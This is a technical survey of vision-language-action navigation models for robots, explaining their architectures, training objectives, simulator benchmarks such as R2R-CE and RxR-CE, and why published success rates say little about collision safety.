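# Robotics foundation models for navigation: how vision-language-action systems are evaluated and where their safety assurance stands

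## Navigation foundation models and the vocabulary of safety assurance

A navigation foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that uses camera images and, usually, an instruction in ordinary language to guide a robot to a goal. It is meant to work in places, and often on robot bodies, that it was not specifically trained for. Since about 2022, universities and companies have built such models for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, drones and cars. Their developers mostly report how often the robot reaches the goal. Anyone who wants to use one of these robots in a hospital or home also needs to know how likely it is to hurt someone.

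For a simple errand, a person might tell a robot to leave the bedroom, go past the sofa and stop at the kitchen table. The robot has to find the door in its camera image, notice the shoes on the floor, recognise the sofa when it comes into view, and keep track of which parts of the instruction it has carried out. It has to decide where to go next and on which side to pass the sofa, then turn that decision into wheel speeds or leg movements and correct them as it goes. Finally, it has to stop in the right place, which is harder than it sounds because the table comes into view well before the robot should stop.

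*Robostral Navigate* (2026), a paper from Mistral AI, describes one way to divide this work. A vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, receives the instruction and the camera images so far. Every two seconds, it marks a point in the current image as the next waypoint, the nearby position the robot should move to. A much smaller network turns the waypoint into a short path ten times a second, and a controller specific to the robot issues motor commands a hundred times a second. Even at a slow indoor speed of half a metre per second, the robot travels a metre between outputs of the vision-language model. If a child runs into the robot's path before the next output, the smaller network and the controller have to respond.

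### Maps and planners, or one network

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In a navigation foundation model, the policy is a neural network. For decades, engineers built policies by hand from separate modules, which *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019) lists as mapping, localisation, planning and low-level control. A classical robot builds a map, locates itself on it, computes a path across the free space and follows that path, steering around whatever its range sensors detect.

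LiDAR measures distance from the reflections of laser pulses it sends out. A depth camera produces an image that records a distance at each pixel. Odometry is a running estimate of how far the robot has moved, based on wheel rotations, for instance. The estimate drifts as errors build up, such as when a wheel slips on a rug and turns without moving the robot.

Classical navigation works well in tidy, predictable buildings. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it becomes fragile when localisation errors accumulate, obstacles move or the building no longer matches the map. *SPIN* (2024) adds that classical methods assume perfect perception and that computing a new path usually takes a lot of computation. The more basic limit is that a classical planner needs a coordinate as its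 goal and cannot use a description such as "the chair beside the window".

An end-to-end model goes from images to motion without a map. The arguments for and against this approach were clear by 2020, when *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020) surveyed 74 papers. In a modular system, an error in the map affects the planner and then the robot's motion; a network whose parts are trained together may avoid this. In the 2019 benchmark, for example, the classical localisation module failed in a narrow corridor with blank walls, while the learned agent got through. However, the 2020 survey noted that end-to-end methods lacked proven reliability in the real world and obscured the functional blocks of the classical pipeline.

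The models have improved enormously since the reliability complaint was made six years ago, but the complaint about obscured blocks remains more relevant. After an accident with a classical robot, an engineer can check whether the map omitted the sofa or the planned path ran too close to it. A single network offers no such intermediate record unless its designers build one in. Most current systems fall between the two designs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) points out that navigation models typically output waypoints or velocities and leave execution to a separate controller.

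### From goal photographs to spoken instructions

The first general navigation models could not follow instructions in language. *GNM* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), in which the user gave the goal as a photograph, aimed to train one policy for many embodiments. An embodiment is a particular robot body, including its size, sensors and way of moving. The team pooled about 60 hours of driving data from six robots, ranging from a small indoor machine with a top speed of half a metre per second to an all-terrain vehicle that reached ten. The trained network then ran on four robots, including a small drone, which the team held at a fixed height of one metre to mimic driving on the ground. The training data contained no drone flights, so this was zero-shot use, which means running a model on a task, place or body for which it had no training examples.

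A year later, the same Berkeley group built on this in *ViNT* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023), defining a robot foundation model as a pretrained model that people can deploy zero-shot in new and useful settings and adapt to a task of their choice. ViNT was trained on over 100 hours of data from eight kinds of robot, and as little as one more hour of data was enough to adapt it to a new environment or robot body. It still needed an image of the goal, though the group could retrain part of it to accept GPS positions or turn-by-turn directions.

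The July 2023 paper *RT-2*, which describes a model for controlling robot arms, introduced the term vision-language-action model (VLA) for a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. *NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to vision-and-language navigation, the task of following a route instruction by camera. The NaVid model takes the instruction and video from a single colour camera, without a map, odometry or depth sensor, and outputs the next step in words, such as a forward move with a distance. It succeeded on about 66% of 200 instructions in four real indoor scenes.

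The two lines began to merge in 2025. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced NavFoM, a single network trained on 8.02 million navigation samples from four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. The samples covered object search, target tracking and driving as well as route instructions. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a network trained on 15.6 million samples. A sentence at the start of its prompt specifies the type of robot being steered, with different wording for an indoor robot and a car. Mistral's team instead trained only on simulated data, using 2.4 million trajectories in 350,000 virtual scenes, then ran the same network weights on two physically very different robots. By November 2026, *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) listed a model that walks a humanoid along indoor routes of about 10 and 30 metres, and another,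 Compass 1, that its developers evaluated on wheeled, four-legged, humanoid and flying robots, in settings that included streets with pedestrians.

General-purpose AI models have meanwhile become good at the same task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 simulated route instructions. The model succeeded on 80, or 88 under an extended evaluation. In the extended evaluation it reached the goal area in 91 episodes but failed to stop properly in three of them. *NavGPT-3* (2026) combines a specialist navigation model with a general one. On a benchmark with long, detailed instructions, the combination had a success rate of 90.43%, compared with 82.39% for the specialist alone, and matched human followers.

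### What training teaches, and where it runs out

Most of these models first learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the network to reproduce what an expert did in each situation. The expert may be a person with a joystick or a program that computes the shortest path through a simulated house. Because experts seldom make mistakes, the training examples rarely show how to recover from one. For example, if a robot trained on shortest paths turns too early on its way to the kitchen and ends up in the bathroom, none of its examples show it how to back out and continue.

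Reinforcement learning is the usual remedy. The model acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. *Robostral Navigate* applied it to 35,000 tasks on which the imitation-trained model could not reliably reach the goal, and reports a further 4% improvement in success rate. The reward at the end of each run was

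reward = −max(2, *d*)

where *d* is the walking distance in metres from the robot's final position to the goal. The reward rises as the robot ends closer to the goal and levels off within two metres, so that the robot has no reason to keep shuffling around the table. The formula has no term for contact. A run that grazes the sofa and a clean run earn the same reward if they end in the same spot. In this system the job of avoiding obstacles falls to the smaller network that draws the path.

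The wrong turn into the bathroom is one case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training conditions and the conditions in which it is used. Other cases include a dirty lens, evening light, a camera mounted lower than usual or an oddly phrased request. Moving from a simulator to a real building combines many of these shifts. When Wang and colleagues put a representative end-to-end model on a physical robot, its success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22%.

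### Capability, reliability and safety

A robot is capable of a task if it can complete it. It is reliable if it completes the task nearly every time under the conditions in which people will actually use it. It is safe if it does not injure anyone or damage anything, whether or not it completes the task. Writers on robotics often fail to distinguish these properties, which causes much confusion.

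*Navigent* (2026) reports that a small wheeled robot succeeded in 27 of 30 trials on errands such as stopping at the second pillar. This is solid evidence of capability but thin evidence of reliability, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 73% to 98%. If the true rate is 90%, a household robot with ten errands a day would fail about once a day. The success rate does not measure safety, because a trial counted as a success when the robot stopped within a metre of the target, regardless of anything it touched on the way.

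A robot can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa. A robot that reaches the table on every run but knocks over a toddler on one of them is reliable but unsafe. If a robot gives up halfway down an empty hall, it has failed at its task but harmed nobody. Some published figures combine reliability and safety. Kadam and Parsa cite a 2026 system, AsyncVLA, that reached its goal without collision in 85% of trials among pedestrians. A reader cannot tell from that number alone whether the robot got lost or hit someone in the other 15%.

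Every safety measure has to be judged partly by how much useful movement it leaves, because a robot that never moves does no useful work. Stopping can also cause harm. A stopped robot can block a fire exit, and a humanoid has to keep balancing even to stand, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone nearby.

Safety also depends on the robot being controlled. The GNM network outputs waypoints on a common scale, and each robot multiplies them by a factor tied to its own top speed. The same output error is therefore twenty times larger, in metres, on the all-terrain vehicle than on the small indoor robot. At top speed, the vehicle also carries 400 times the kinetic energy per kilogram. It makes little sense to call the network safe or unsafe without specifying the robot, its speed and the people around it.

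### What safety assurance means

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds, before a system is deployed, for confidence that its risk is acceptable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. No machine that moves among people has zero risk, so some person or institution has to judge what is acceptable and answer for that judgement.

For the kitchen errand, the work might begin with an operating domain, which states the places, speeds, weather and people the robot is meant to work among. This could be single-storey flats with dry floors, at no more than half a metre per second, with children possibly present. The team then asks how harm could occur there. A toddler may be sitting below the camera's field of view, or the depth sensor may fail to detect a glass table. For each hazard, the team needs a measure that prevents or limits the harm, and evidence that the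 measure works. The measure might be a runtime guard, a separate component that checks each proposed movement and can veto it. A safety case is the structured argument that connects the operating domain, hazards, measures and evidence.

Test runs alone will rarely supply enough evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone on fewer than one run in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 representative runs without an injury, and would have to start again after any change that might affect the result. Published trials of navigation models on physical robots, such as the 30 and the 200 above, fall far short of that number and were designed to measure something else.

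Foundation models make safety assurance harder because assurance rests on a stated operating domain, while much of the appeal of these models is that they work in settings nobody listed in advance. Shah and colleagues, who developed ViNT, include zero-shot deployment in their definition of a robot foundation model, and according to *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, supporting a new type of robot takes only a new prompt template. That may well be true of capability, but safety evidence from one robot does not automatically apply to another, since a heavier robot needs more room to stop and a taller one may not see the floor in front of it.

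The choice of sensors raises a similar difficulty. NaVid and Robostral Navigate do not use LiDAR or depth cameras. The Mistral team sensibly points out that every additional sensor narrows the range of robots that can run the model and raises the cost of each one. But a guard that keeps the robot half a metre from the nearest obstacle needs the distance to that obstacle. A team that leaves out range sensors must therefore either add one for the guard or find another way to show that the robot will not run into people.

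## How the models turn images and instructions into motion

How designers divide the work of navigation determines whether any part of a robot can measure the distance to a person. Published systems follow four broad designs: policies that steer towards the place shown in a photograph, video-language models that output a path, layered systems in which a large network sets the direction and a small one steers, and robot-arm models retrained to drive. For safety, the most important differences are which component avoids obstacles and what sensors that component has.

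### Steering towards a photograph

GNM, ViNT and NoMaD (a 2023 successor from the same Berkeley group) take as input the last few frames from a forward camera and a photograph of the goal. They output a few waypoints and an estimate of the number of time steps to the goal. A simple controller then turns a waypoint into wheel speeds.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand. Developers usually take a recorded drive and, as *GemNav* (2026) describes the practice, pick the goal and the future waypoints at fixed frame offsets along it. The positions the robot actually reached are the correct waypoints, and the number of frames to the goal image is the correct distance. In its basic form, training reduces

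loss = Σₖ ‖ŵₖ − wₖ‖² + λ(d̂ − d)²

where ŵₖ and wₖ are the predicted and recorded positions of waypoint *k*, d̂ and d are the predicted and recorded distances to the goal in time steps, and λ sets how much the distance estimate counts.

The squared error penalises deviations equally in all directions. If the person with the joystick passed a table leg with 20 centimetres to spare, a predicted path 20 centimetres closer hits the leg and one 20 centimetres farther away clears it by 40, but both have the same loss. The formula has no term for obstacles, so the policy's behaviour around them comes from how the recorded drivers steered.

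A photograph works as a goal only if it shows a place fairly close to the robot, so a kitchen two rooms away is too far. For longer trips, an operator first drives the robot along the route and saves images at regular intervals. The robot can then use this chain of images as a map. As it drives, the network estimates the distance from the current view to several stored images around the robot's last known place in the chain, and the closest image gives its current position. The robot steers towards the next image and moves on to the one after it when the estimated distance falls below a threshold. Where recorded routes cross, the images form a graph, and a shortest-path search picks the sequence to follow.

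Engineers call this a topological map because it records which places connect, without their positions in metres. It also does not record which parts of the floor are free, so if someone has left a suitcase in the hallway since the recording, the chain still leads straight through the suitcase. Only the network's response to the current frame can steer the robot around it.

Training with squared error causes problems when there is more than one good way around an obstacle, as there often is. If half the recorded drivers passed a chair on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error runs down the middle, into the chair. *ABot-N0* (2026), a report on a newer model from Alibaba's AMAP CV Lab, gives this as a reason to avoid plain regression. NoMaD instead uses diffusion, in which the network starts from a random path and removes a little noise at each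 of several steps until a plausible path remains. Different random starts can lead to the left or right path, and seldom to the average. NoMaD's developers also hid the goal image in half of the training examples, so the same network can explore without a goal.

In all three models, only the network that draws the path avoids obstacles, and its only sensor is a colour camera.

### Video and an instruction in, a path out

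Like NaVid, NavFoM uses a video-language model, but it outputs a path as numbers instead of words. This format suits robots that move in very different ways.

A language model processes its input as tokens, each a list of numbers that represents part of a word or image. NavFoM's image encoders condense the newest frame from each camera into 64 tokens and each older frame into four. These tokens do not indicate which camera took the frame, or when. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an indicator token for each frame, which is the sum of three vectors:

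E = E_base + f_time(*t*) + f_angle(*φ*)

Here *t* is the time step, *φ* is the direction the camera points, and E_base indicates that the tokens that follow are image tokens. The angle is encoded by its sine and cosine, so cameras at 359 degrees and 1 degree get similar tokens. With these markers, the same network can run on a robot with one camera or eight.

A long route produces more frames than the network can process quickly, so a sampling rule discards some of them. At time *T*, the probability of keeping a frame from time *t* is

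P(*t*) = (1 − ε)e^(*k*(*t* − *T*)/*T*) + ε, with ε = 0.1

The software chooses *k* to keep the total number of tokens within a fixed budget. It nearly always keeps recent frames, and even the oldest have at least a 10% chance of being kept. A budget of 1,600 tokens leaves room for about 307 past frames from a single camera, or about 67 from each of four cameras.

A language model with seven billion parameters computes one action vector from the instruction and these tokens. A three-layer network converts the vector into eight waypoints, each with a position and heading, plus a height for drones. The training loss is again the squared error between predicted and recorded waypoints, combined with a loss for answering questions about images and videos.

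Of the 8.02 million navigation samples, 2.94 million are simulated indoor routes with instructions and 429,000 are simulated drone routes. About a million involve searching for objects, 897,000 following a person and 681,000 driving. The remaining 2.03 million come from YouTube videos, for which software wrote the instructions and estimated the camera's path. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions and path estimates are imperfect, but value the videos' real-world scenes. For the indoor routes, they also varied the simulated camera's height between 0.6 and 1.5 metres so that the network would work on robots of different builds.

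On physical robots, NavFoM ran on a remote server that took up to half a second to produce a path. Each robot's off-the-shelf local planner, a program for short-range motion, then steered it along the path's waypoints. NavFoM relies only on colour cameras to avoid obstacles. Some local planners also check the path against LiDAR or a depth camera, while others just follow it. The same network ran on four-legged, humanoid, wheeled and flying robots, so protection against collisions could differ between robots.

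*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes a broadly similar model, which takes in colour images, outputs eight waypoints and is trained with a squared-error loss. It labels frames with ordinary words such as "Front View" instead of special vectors. It also divides its token budget unevenly between cameras. In the example settings, the front camera has four times the weight of the rear one, because the front view shows obstacles, free paths and landmarks while the rear view mostly provides redundant context. This is sensible for following a route, but it gives the model its coarsest picture of anyone approaching from behind, which matters if the robot reverses or turns.

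The Qwen team also shows how training data can teach a model to keep a margin from obstacles when the loss has no term for it. The two million object-search samples use routes from simulated buildings, and for most of them the team drew the path along the centre line of the free space to keep the robot away from walls. A shortest path, by contrast, passes as close to a corner as the planner allows, so a network that imitates such paths has no examples of keeping farther away. In other samples, the robot slows down over the last 1.5 metres before its goal.

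A larger model can direct Qwen-RobotNav. To find a mug, for instance, a planner based on Qwen3.6-Plus sends Qwen-RobotNav to search the kitchen, receives a short text record of what was found, and chooses where to look next. Qwen-RobotNav does the steering and outputs a new path about five times a second.

### A large model that points and a small one that steers

Mistral's *Robostral Navigate* also splits steering between separate networks and leaves the motors to a conventional controller. A large vision-language model is good at relating "go past the sofa" to an image, but it is slow. Avoiding the sofa requires little language understanding but frequent updates, so a separate network handles it.

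| Component | How often it runs | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, 8 billion parameters | Every 2 seconds | The instruction and the colour images so far | The next waypoint, or a stop signal |
| Diffusion policy, 121 million parameters | 10 times a second | The waypoint, the image it refers to, the current image, and the robot's height and radius | 30 small moves covering the next second |
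| Motion controller specific to the robot | 100 times a second | The small moves | Motor commands |

On the kitchen errand, the bedroom door might be the furthest part of the route in view. The vision-language model then outputs five numbers:

(*u*, *v*, Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*θ*)

The first two values are the image coordinates of a spot on the floor at the door. Δ*x* and Δ*y* give that spot's displacement in metres, and Δ*θ* is how far the robot's heading should have changed by the time it arrives. The developers prefer the pixel because it depends less on the robot. A pixel on the doorway marks the doorway whatever the camera's lens or height, but to predict a displacement in metres, the network must estimate scale.

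The model cannot point to a waypoint that is outside the image, for example because the robot has to turn around. It then leaves out *u* and *v* and gives only the displacement and heading. About 10% of the training data covers this case, and the rest also trains the model to predict displacements. This metric fallback sends the robot towards floor that the camera does not yet show, so the diffusion policy cannot respond to a toddler sitting there until the robot has turned far enough to bring the child into view.

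The robot keeps moving while the large model computes, so the mark refers to a slightly old image. The diffusion policy therefore receives both that image and the current one. It also receives the robot's height and radius, because a wide robot may not fit through a gap that a narrow one can.

The team varied the robot's height from 0.4 to 1.8 metres and its radius from 15 to 45 centimetres across the 2.4 million simulated training trajectories, along with the height and tilt of the camera. To save computation, they packed each run into one long sequence instead of repeating the whole history at every step, which cut the number of training tokens by a factor of 22. A mask hides the correct earlier actions from the network because it could otherwise rely on them instead of the images, and a real robot would not have those actions available.

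After imitation learning, the vision-language model underwent reinforcement learning with the reward −max(2, distance to goal). The algorithm, CISPO, scores each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts end 1, 2, 6 and 9 metres from the goal. Their rewards are −2, −2, −6 and −9, and the average is −4.75. Training makes the choices in the two attempts above the average more likely and those in the other two less likely. Since the reward has no collision term, a collision lowers an attempt's reward only if it leaves the robot further from the goal.

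That might be acceptable if there were good evidence that the diffusion policy avoids obstacles reliably. But the policy senses its surroundings only through the same colour camera, and the paper gives no figures for how well it avoids obstacles. In the benchmark runs, a path-finding program from the simulator moved the robot between waypoints, so the published success rates measure the large model's choice of waypoints, not the diffusion policy. Because the two networks share a camera, glare or a dirty lens would also degrade both at once.

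### Range sensors and safety rewards

ABot-N0 also splits the work between a slow layer and a fast one, but its fast layer uses a range sensor. Its main network combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a flow-matching head, which, like diffusion, turns random numbers into a path and can represent several good routes. The network produces five waypoints twice a second. The developers judged this rate too low for stable obstacle avoidance in crowded or changing places, so they added a small neural controller that runs more than ten times a second. The controller takes the waypoints and an occupancy map, a grid built from LiDAR readings that marks blocked ground, and outputs forward, sideways and turning speeds.

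On the four-legged test robot, the waypoint model and the controller both ran on board, while a planner for longer missions ran on a cloud server. If the connection drops, the robot loses the planner but can still avoid obstacles. The controller's distance measurements do not depend on the cameras, so a smeared lens need not disable both the waypoint model and the controller.

There are still gaps. LiDAR pulses can pass through glass. The controller is a learned network that its developers fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so its behaviour in unfamiliar situations needs separate evidence. The mapping software also filters out brief readings as noise. This helps prevent needless stops, but a person who steps into the path could appear on the map late.

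The developers trained ABot-N0 on 16.9 million trajectories and five million reasoning samples. They then fine-tuned the part that draws the path, using a reward with four weighted terms:

R = w₁R_social + w₂R_expert + w₃R_smooth + w₄R_efficiency

The social term heavily penalises any path that crosses a lawn or restricted traffic lane or runs into a pedestrian. The other terms favour paths that resemble the expert's, are smooth and make progress. Unlike Mistral's reward, this one distinguishes paths that hit a pedestrian from paths that don't, at least in a simulator that supplies each pedestrian's position.

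*ABot-N1* (2026) describes the lab's next model, which is closer to Mistral's design. A slow network with four billion parameters marks a safe spot on the ground, about three metres ahead indoors and five outdoors, and also marks the goal when it comes into view. A fast network with two billion parameters turns these marks and the current images into five waypoints. The developers argue that the fast network can use plain regression without averaging the left and right routes around an obstacle, because the slow network has already determined which side to pass.

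The slow network was trained on 13.3 million samples and the fast one on a separate set of 16.4 million. The fast network's data includes marks that are a few frames old and recorded paths that start off course and then return to the route, so it contains examples of recovery from mistakes.

For route instructions and object search, the slow network also writes out its reasoning. The marks and text provide part of the intermediate record that a single network lacks. After a collision with the sofa, an engineer could check whether the slow network marked a bad spot or the fast network strayed on the way to a good one. The marks are better evidence than the text, because a plausible explanation may not reflect how the network actually chose the mark.

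Reinforcement learning for the slow network includes a term for clearance. Let *d* be the distance from the marked spot to the nearest place the robot should not enter, such as an obstacle or a traffic lane. If *d* is at least the safe distance d_safe, the term is constant. Below that, it is

R_safety = −α·e^(β(d_safe − *d*))

where α and β are positive constants. Each further step into the margin multiplies the penalty, so a mark right beside an obstacle costs far more than one just inside the margin. The constant section means that the robot gains nothing by staying much further away than it needs to, which would make doorways hard to pass.

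A penalty of this kind can teach a network to do nothing. The developers recognized that the slow network could avoid the penalty without navigating well, by omitting the mark or keeping the robot in place. They balanced the safety term against the reward for accurate marks and added a large penalty for omitted marks.

The safety term measures clearance at the marked spot, but the fast network generates the path to it. Marking a clear spot on the far side of a coffee table therefore does not ensure a safe path around the table. The developers applied this training only to tasks whose goal is a coordinate. On the two harder person-following tests, the model had a higher collision rate than ABot-N0, and the developers suggest adding an explicit reward for avoiding collisions in future work.

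The version of ABot-N1 that ran on a physical robot had different networks, which were smaller than those that produced the simulator results. To fit the onboard computer, the developers used a slow network with two billion parameters and a diffusion-based fast network with 306 million, and ran the whole system at ten cycles a second. The robot also carried LiDAR and built an occupancy map, but the fast network's inputs in the published design are camera images, the marks, the text and the task. The paper does not specify which component can overrule a waypoint when the map shows an obstacle.

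### Robot-arm models retrained to drive

General VLAs such as OpenVLA and π0 turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm and its gripper. To adapt such a model for driving, developers replace the arm movements with two numbers, linear velocity *v* (forward speed) and angular velocity *ω* (rate of turning). They then fine-tune the model on recorded drives that pair the images and instruction with the speeds the operator commanded. The robot follows an arc with radius *v*/*ω*. For example, at half a metre per second and half a radian per second, the radius is one metre.

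These models encode their output in different ways. *GemNav* explains that OpenVLA divides the range of each output into bins and predicts one token per bin, which limits the robot to a fixed set of values. With 256 bins for turning rates between −1 and 1 radian per second, neighboring values are about 0.008 radians per second apart, so the rounding error is small. π0 generates continuous values by flow matching. Its successor π0.5 uses compressed discrete tokens in pretraining and continuous values when it runs.

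A navigation system that starts from a general model may need very little driving data. GemNav starts from a general language model that accepts images and has no robot-arm training, and its developers adapted it with a single 8.7-hour dataset. They report that it transfers to new environments and robot bodies, which is impressive for so little data, since NavFoM used millions of samples. But 8.7 hours of driving can include only a limited number of hazards such as glass doors, wet floors and children who change direction, and web images give little practice in steering around them.

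In the basic version of this design, the fine-tuned network is the only component that avoids obstacles. It relies on whatever cameras the robot has, and the wheel controller carries out the speeds it commands. Pretraining on robot-arm tasks may only help a little with learning to avoid obstacles, because most of those tasks require the robot to touch something.

Velocity commands also change what a runtime guard has to check. A guard can check a waypoint, and the straight line to it, against a map of obstacles before the robot moves. Because a velocity has no endpoint, the guard has to assume how long the robot will keep to it and check the resulting arc, which is a metre long after two seconds in the example above. If the next command arrives late, the robot continues along the arc unless a timer stops it.

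## Standard simulator benchmarks and what their scores measure

Most developers of navigation foundation models publish scores on two simulator benchmarks, R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments) and RxR-CE (Room-Across-Room in Continuous Environments). In both, a simulated robot starts inside a 3D scan of a real building, receives a written route instruction and tries to stop at the right place. The best scores have more than doubled since 2024. This is good evidence that models have become better at following instructions, but the scores provide little evidence of whether a robot would hit anything on the way.

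### Scanned buildings and the 3-metre rule

In the original R2R and RxR tests, an agent jumped between fixed viewpoints. *Verify then Steer* (2026), a paper on recovering from navigation errors, explains that the CE versions turn those routes into paths a robot can follow in Habitat, a simulator that renders the camera view from any position. The simulated buildings are scans from the Matterport3D collection. The robot moves forward 25 centimetres at a time and turns in steps of 15 degrees in R2R-CE or 30 degrees in RxR-CE. An episode ends when the model signals a stop or reaches a limit, usually 500 actions. It succeeds if the robot has stopped within 3 metres of the goal. Habitat measures this distance along the shortest walkable path, so a robot separated from the goal by a wall can fail even if it is within 3 metres in a straight line.

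According to *SC²-WM* (2026), R2R-CE contains 5,611 routes, all shortest paths between two points. Its instructions are in English, while RxR-CE also has instructions in Hindi and Telugu. *MATCH* (2026) describes the RxR-CE routes as much longer and not always direct. The RxR-CE instructions are also more detailed. One sends the robot around a dining table with the cabinets on its left, then past a stove and a pool table to an open door beside a study.

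Developers usually report results on the "validation unseen" episodes, which take place in buildings not used for training, as *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) confirms. R2R-CE has 1,839 of these episodes and RxR-CE has 11,006, though many teams use only RxR-CE's 3,669 English episodes. This split is a sensible test of whether a model can handle an unfamiliar home, but the English RxR-CE episodes come from only 11 buildings.

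The simulated robots are also unusually slim, with a radius of 10 centimetres in R2R-CE and 18 centimetres in RxR-CE. The R2R-CE robot can therefore pass between a sofa and a wall 25 centimetres apart, a gap too narrow for most robots that a hospital would buy.

Object-search benchmarks are similar, but the robot has to find an object given only its name. HM3D-OVON, a common example, uses a different set of scanned buildings and a wide vocabulary of objects. Zhang and colleagues report that NavFoM succeeded in 45.2% of its episodes without training on the benchmark, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier model, which was trained on it. Scores depend heavily on which objects the robot has to find. *NavGPT-3* reports 75.3% on a benchmark with six large, distinctive kinds of object and 59.2% on another with 21 kinds, including cushions and towels.

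### Five metrics

Navigation error is the average distance in metres between the robot's final position and the goal, so a few runs that end far from the goal can raise it sharply. Robostral Navigate's navigation error on R2R-CE is 3.20 metres, which is outside the success radius, even though more than three quarters of its runs ended inside it. If the successful runs ended an average of one metre from the goal, the failed runs would have ended an average of nearly 11 metres away.

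Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot stopped within 3 metres of the goal. Oracle success is the share in which it came within 3 metres at any point. The difference between the two shows how often a model reached the goal area but failed to recognise it. For Robostral Navigate, oracle success is 81.3% and success is 77.4%. Out of 1,839 episodes, the robot passed through the goal area without stopping in about 70 and never came within 3 metres of the goal in about 340.

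Success weighted by path length, or SPL, also takes detours into account:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot succeeds after driving 12.5 metres, the episode scores 10/12.5 = 0.8. A failed episode scores 0. The denominator uses the maximum of pᵢ and ℓᵢ because a robot can succeed while stopping up to 3 metres short of the goal, and dividing by pᵢ alone could then give a score above 1.

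SPL is harder to interpret on RxR-CE, where an instruction may describe a route longer than the shortest path to the goal. If the described route is 12.5 metres and the shortest path is 10 metres, a robot that follows the instruction perfectly scores 0.8, while one that ignores it and takes the shortest path scores 1.

Normalised dynamic time warping, or nDTW, corrects for this by comparing the robot's path with the reference route. The calculation matches points on the two paths in order, in the way that makes the total distance between matched points as small as possible. Then

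nDTW = exp(−D / (n · 3 m))

where D is that total distance and n is the number of points on the reference route. Identical paths score 1. If the total comes to one metre per reference point, the score is about 0.72. Even people do not come close to a perfect score: human followers of the original RxR instructions averaged 0.777.

None of these metrics records what the robot touched, how fast it was going or how near it came to anything fragile.

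### From 37% to 81.5%

The table below gives scores on the unseen validation episodes. The scores come from the comparison tables in *Robostral Navigate*, *NavGPT-3*, *X-Nav Technical Report* and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which mostly repeat the figures that each model's developers published.

| System | Year | Camera views | R2R-CE success | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success |
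|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 2024 | One | 37.0% | 35.0% | 45.7% |
| NavFoM | 2025 | One | 56.2% | 51.2% | 57.4% |
| NavFoM | 2025 | Several | 61.7% | 55.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | 2026 | One | 65.7% | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| ABot-N0 | 2026 | Several | 66.4% | 63.9% | 69.3% |
| ABot-N1 | 2026 | Three | 70.9% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | 2026 | Several | 72.1% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| NavGPT VLA, 8B | October 2026 | Four | 76.9% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
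| Robostral Navigate | July 2026 | One | 77.4% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| NavGPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | Four | 81.5% | 70.4% | 90.4% |

In two years, the failure rate on R2R-CE fell from 63% for NaVid to 23% for Robostral Navigate. NavGPT-3, which uses GPT-6 Astra to direct the specialist model NavGPT VLA, then cut it to 18.5%. That change is far too large to be measurement error. *X-Nav Technical Report*, published a month later, still lists NavGPT-3 as the leader on both benchmarks.

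NavGPT-3 has a higher success rate than Robostral Navigate but a lower SPL. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which is about 96% for Robostral Navigate and 86% for NavGPT-3. This gap fits NavGPT-3's design, in which a planner can detect that the specialist model has gone wrong and send the robot back to a place it visited earlier. Backtracking rescues some runs but lengthens their paths.

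### Why small differences mean little

The number of cameras alone can change a score as much as a new generation of model can. Qwen-RobotNav gained 6.4 points on R2R-CE and NavFoM gained 7 points on RxR-CE when they had views all around the robot instead of only ahead. Robostral Navigate's result is more impressive because it used a single camera.

Training data varies just as much. *GlanceNav* (2026) distinguishes models trained only on the benchmarks' own training routes, as its own model was, from those that also used outside data. More data can raise scores considerably. The 8-billion-parameter NavGPT VLA scored 65.3% on R2R-CE with 1.7 million training examples and 76.9% with 19.28 million. A ranking by success rate therefore reflects both the quality of a model's design and the amount of data used to train it.

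Some entries cover only a small sample of episodes. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) notes that developers usually run trained models on the full set but test general-purpose AI models on 100 episodes to save money. At a success rate of 80%, a 100-episode sample has a margin of error of about eight points either way. On the 100 R2R-CE episodes that researchers commonly use, NavGPT VLA scored 71%, six points below its score on all 1,839.

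GPT-6 Astra's results on those same 100 episodes show how much scores also depend on the software around a model. In *NavGPT-3*, it scored 72% when it could only look around, move and stop, and 83% when it also had a map of the places it had seen and could return to them. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it scored 80% with one forward camera and notes it had prepared in the training buildings. That study's extended score of 88% is not comparable with any of these, because the team raised the limit from 500 actions to 5,000 only for episodes that had failed and kept the better result, so the score could not fall.

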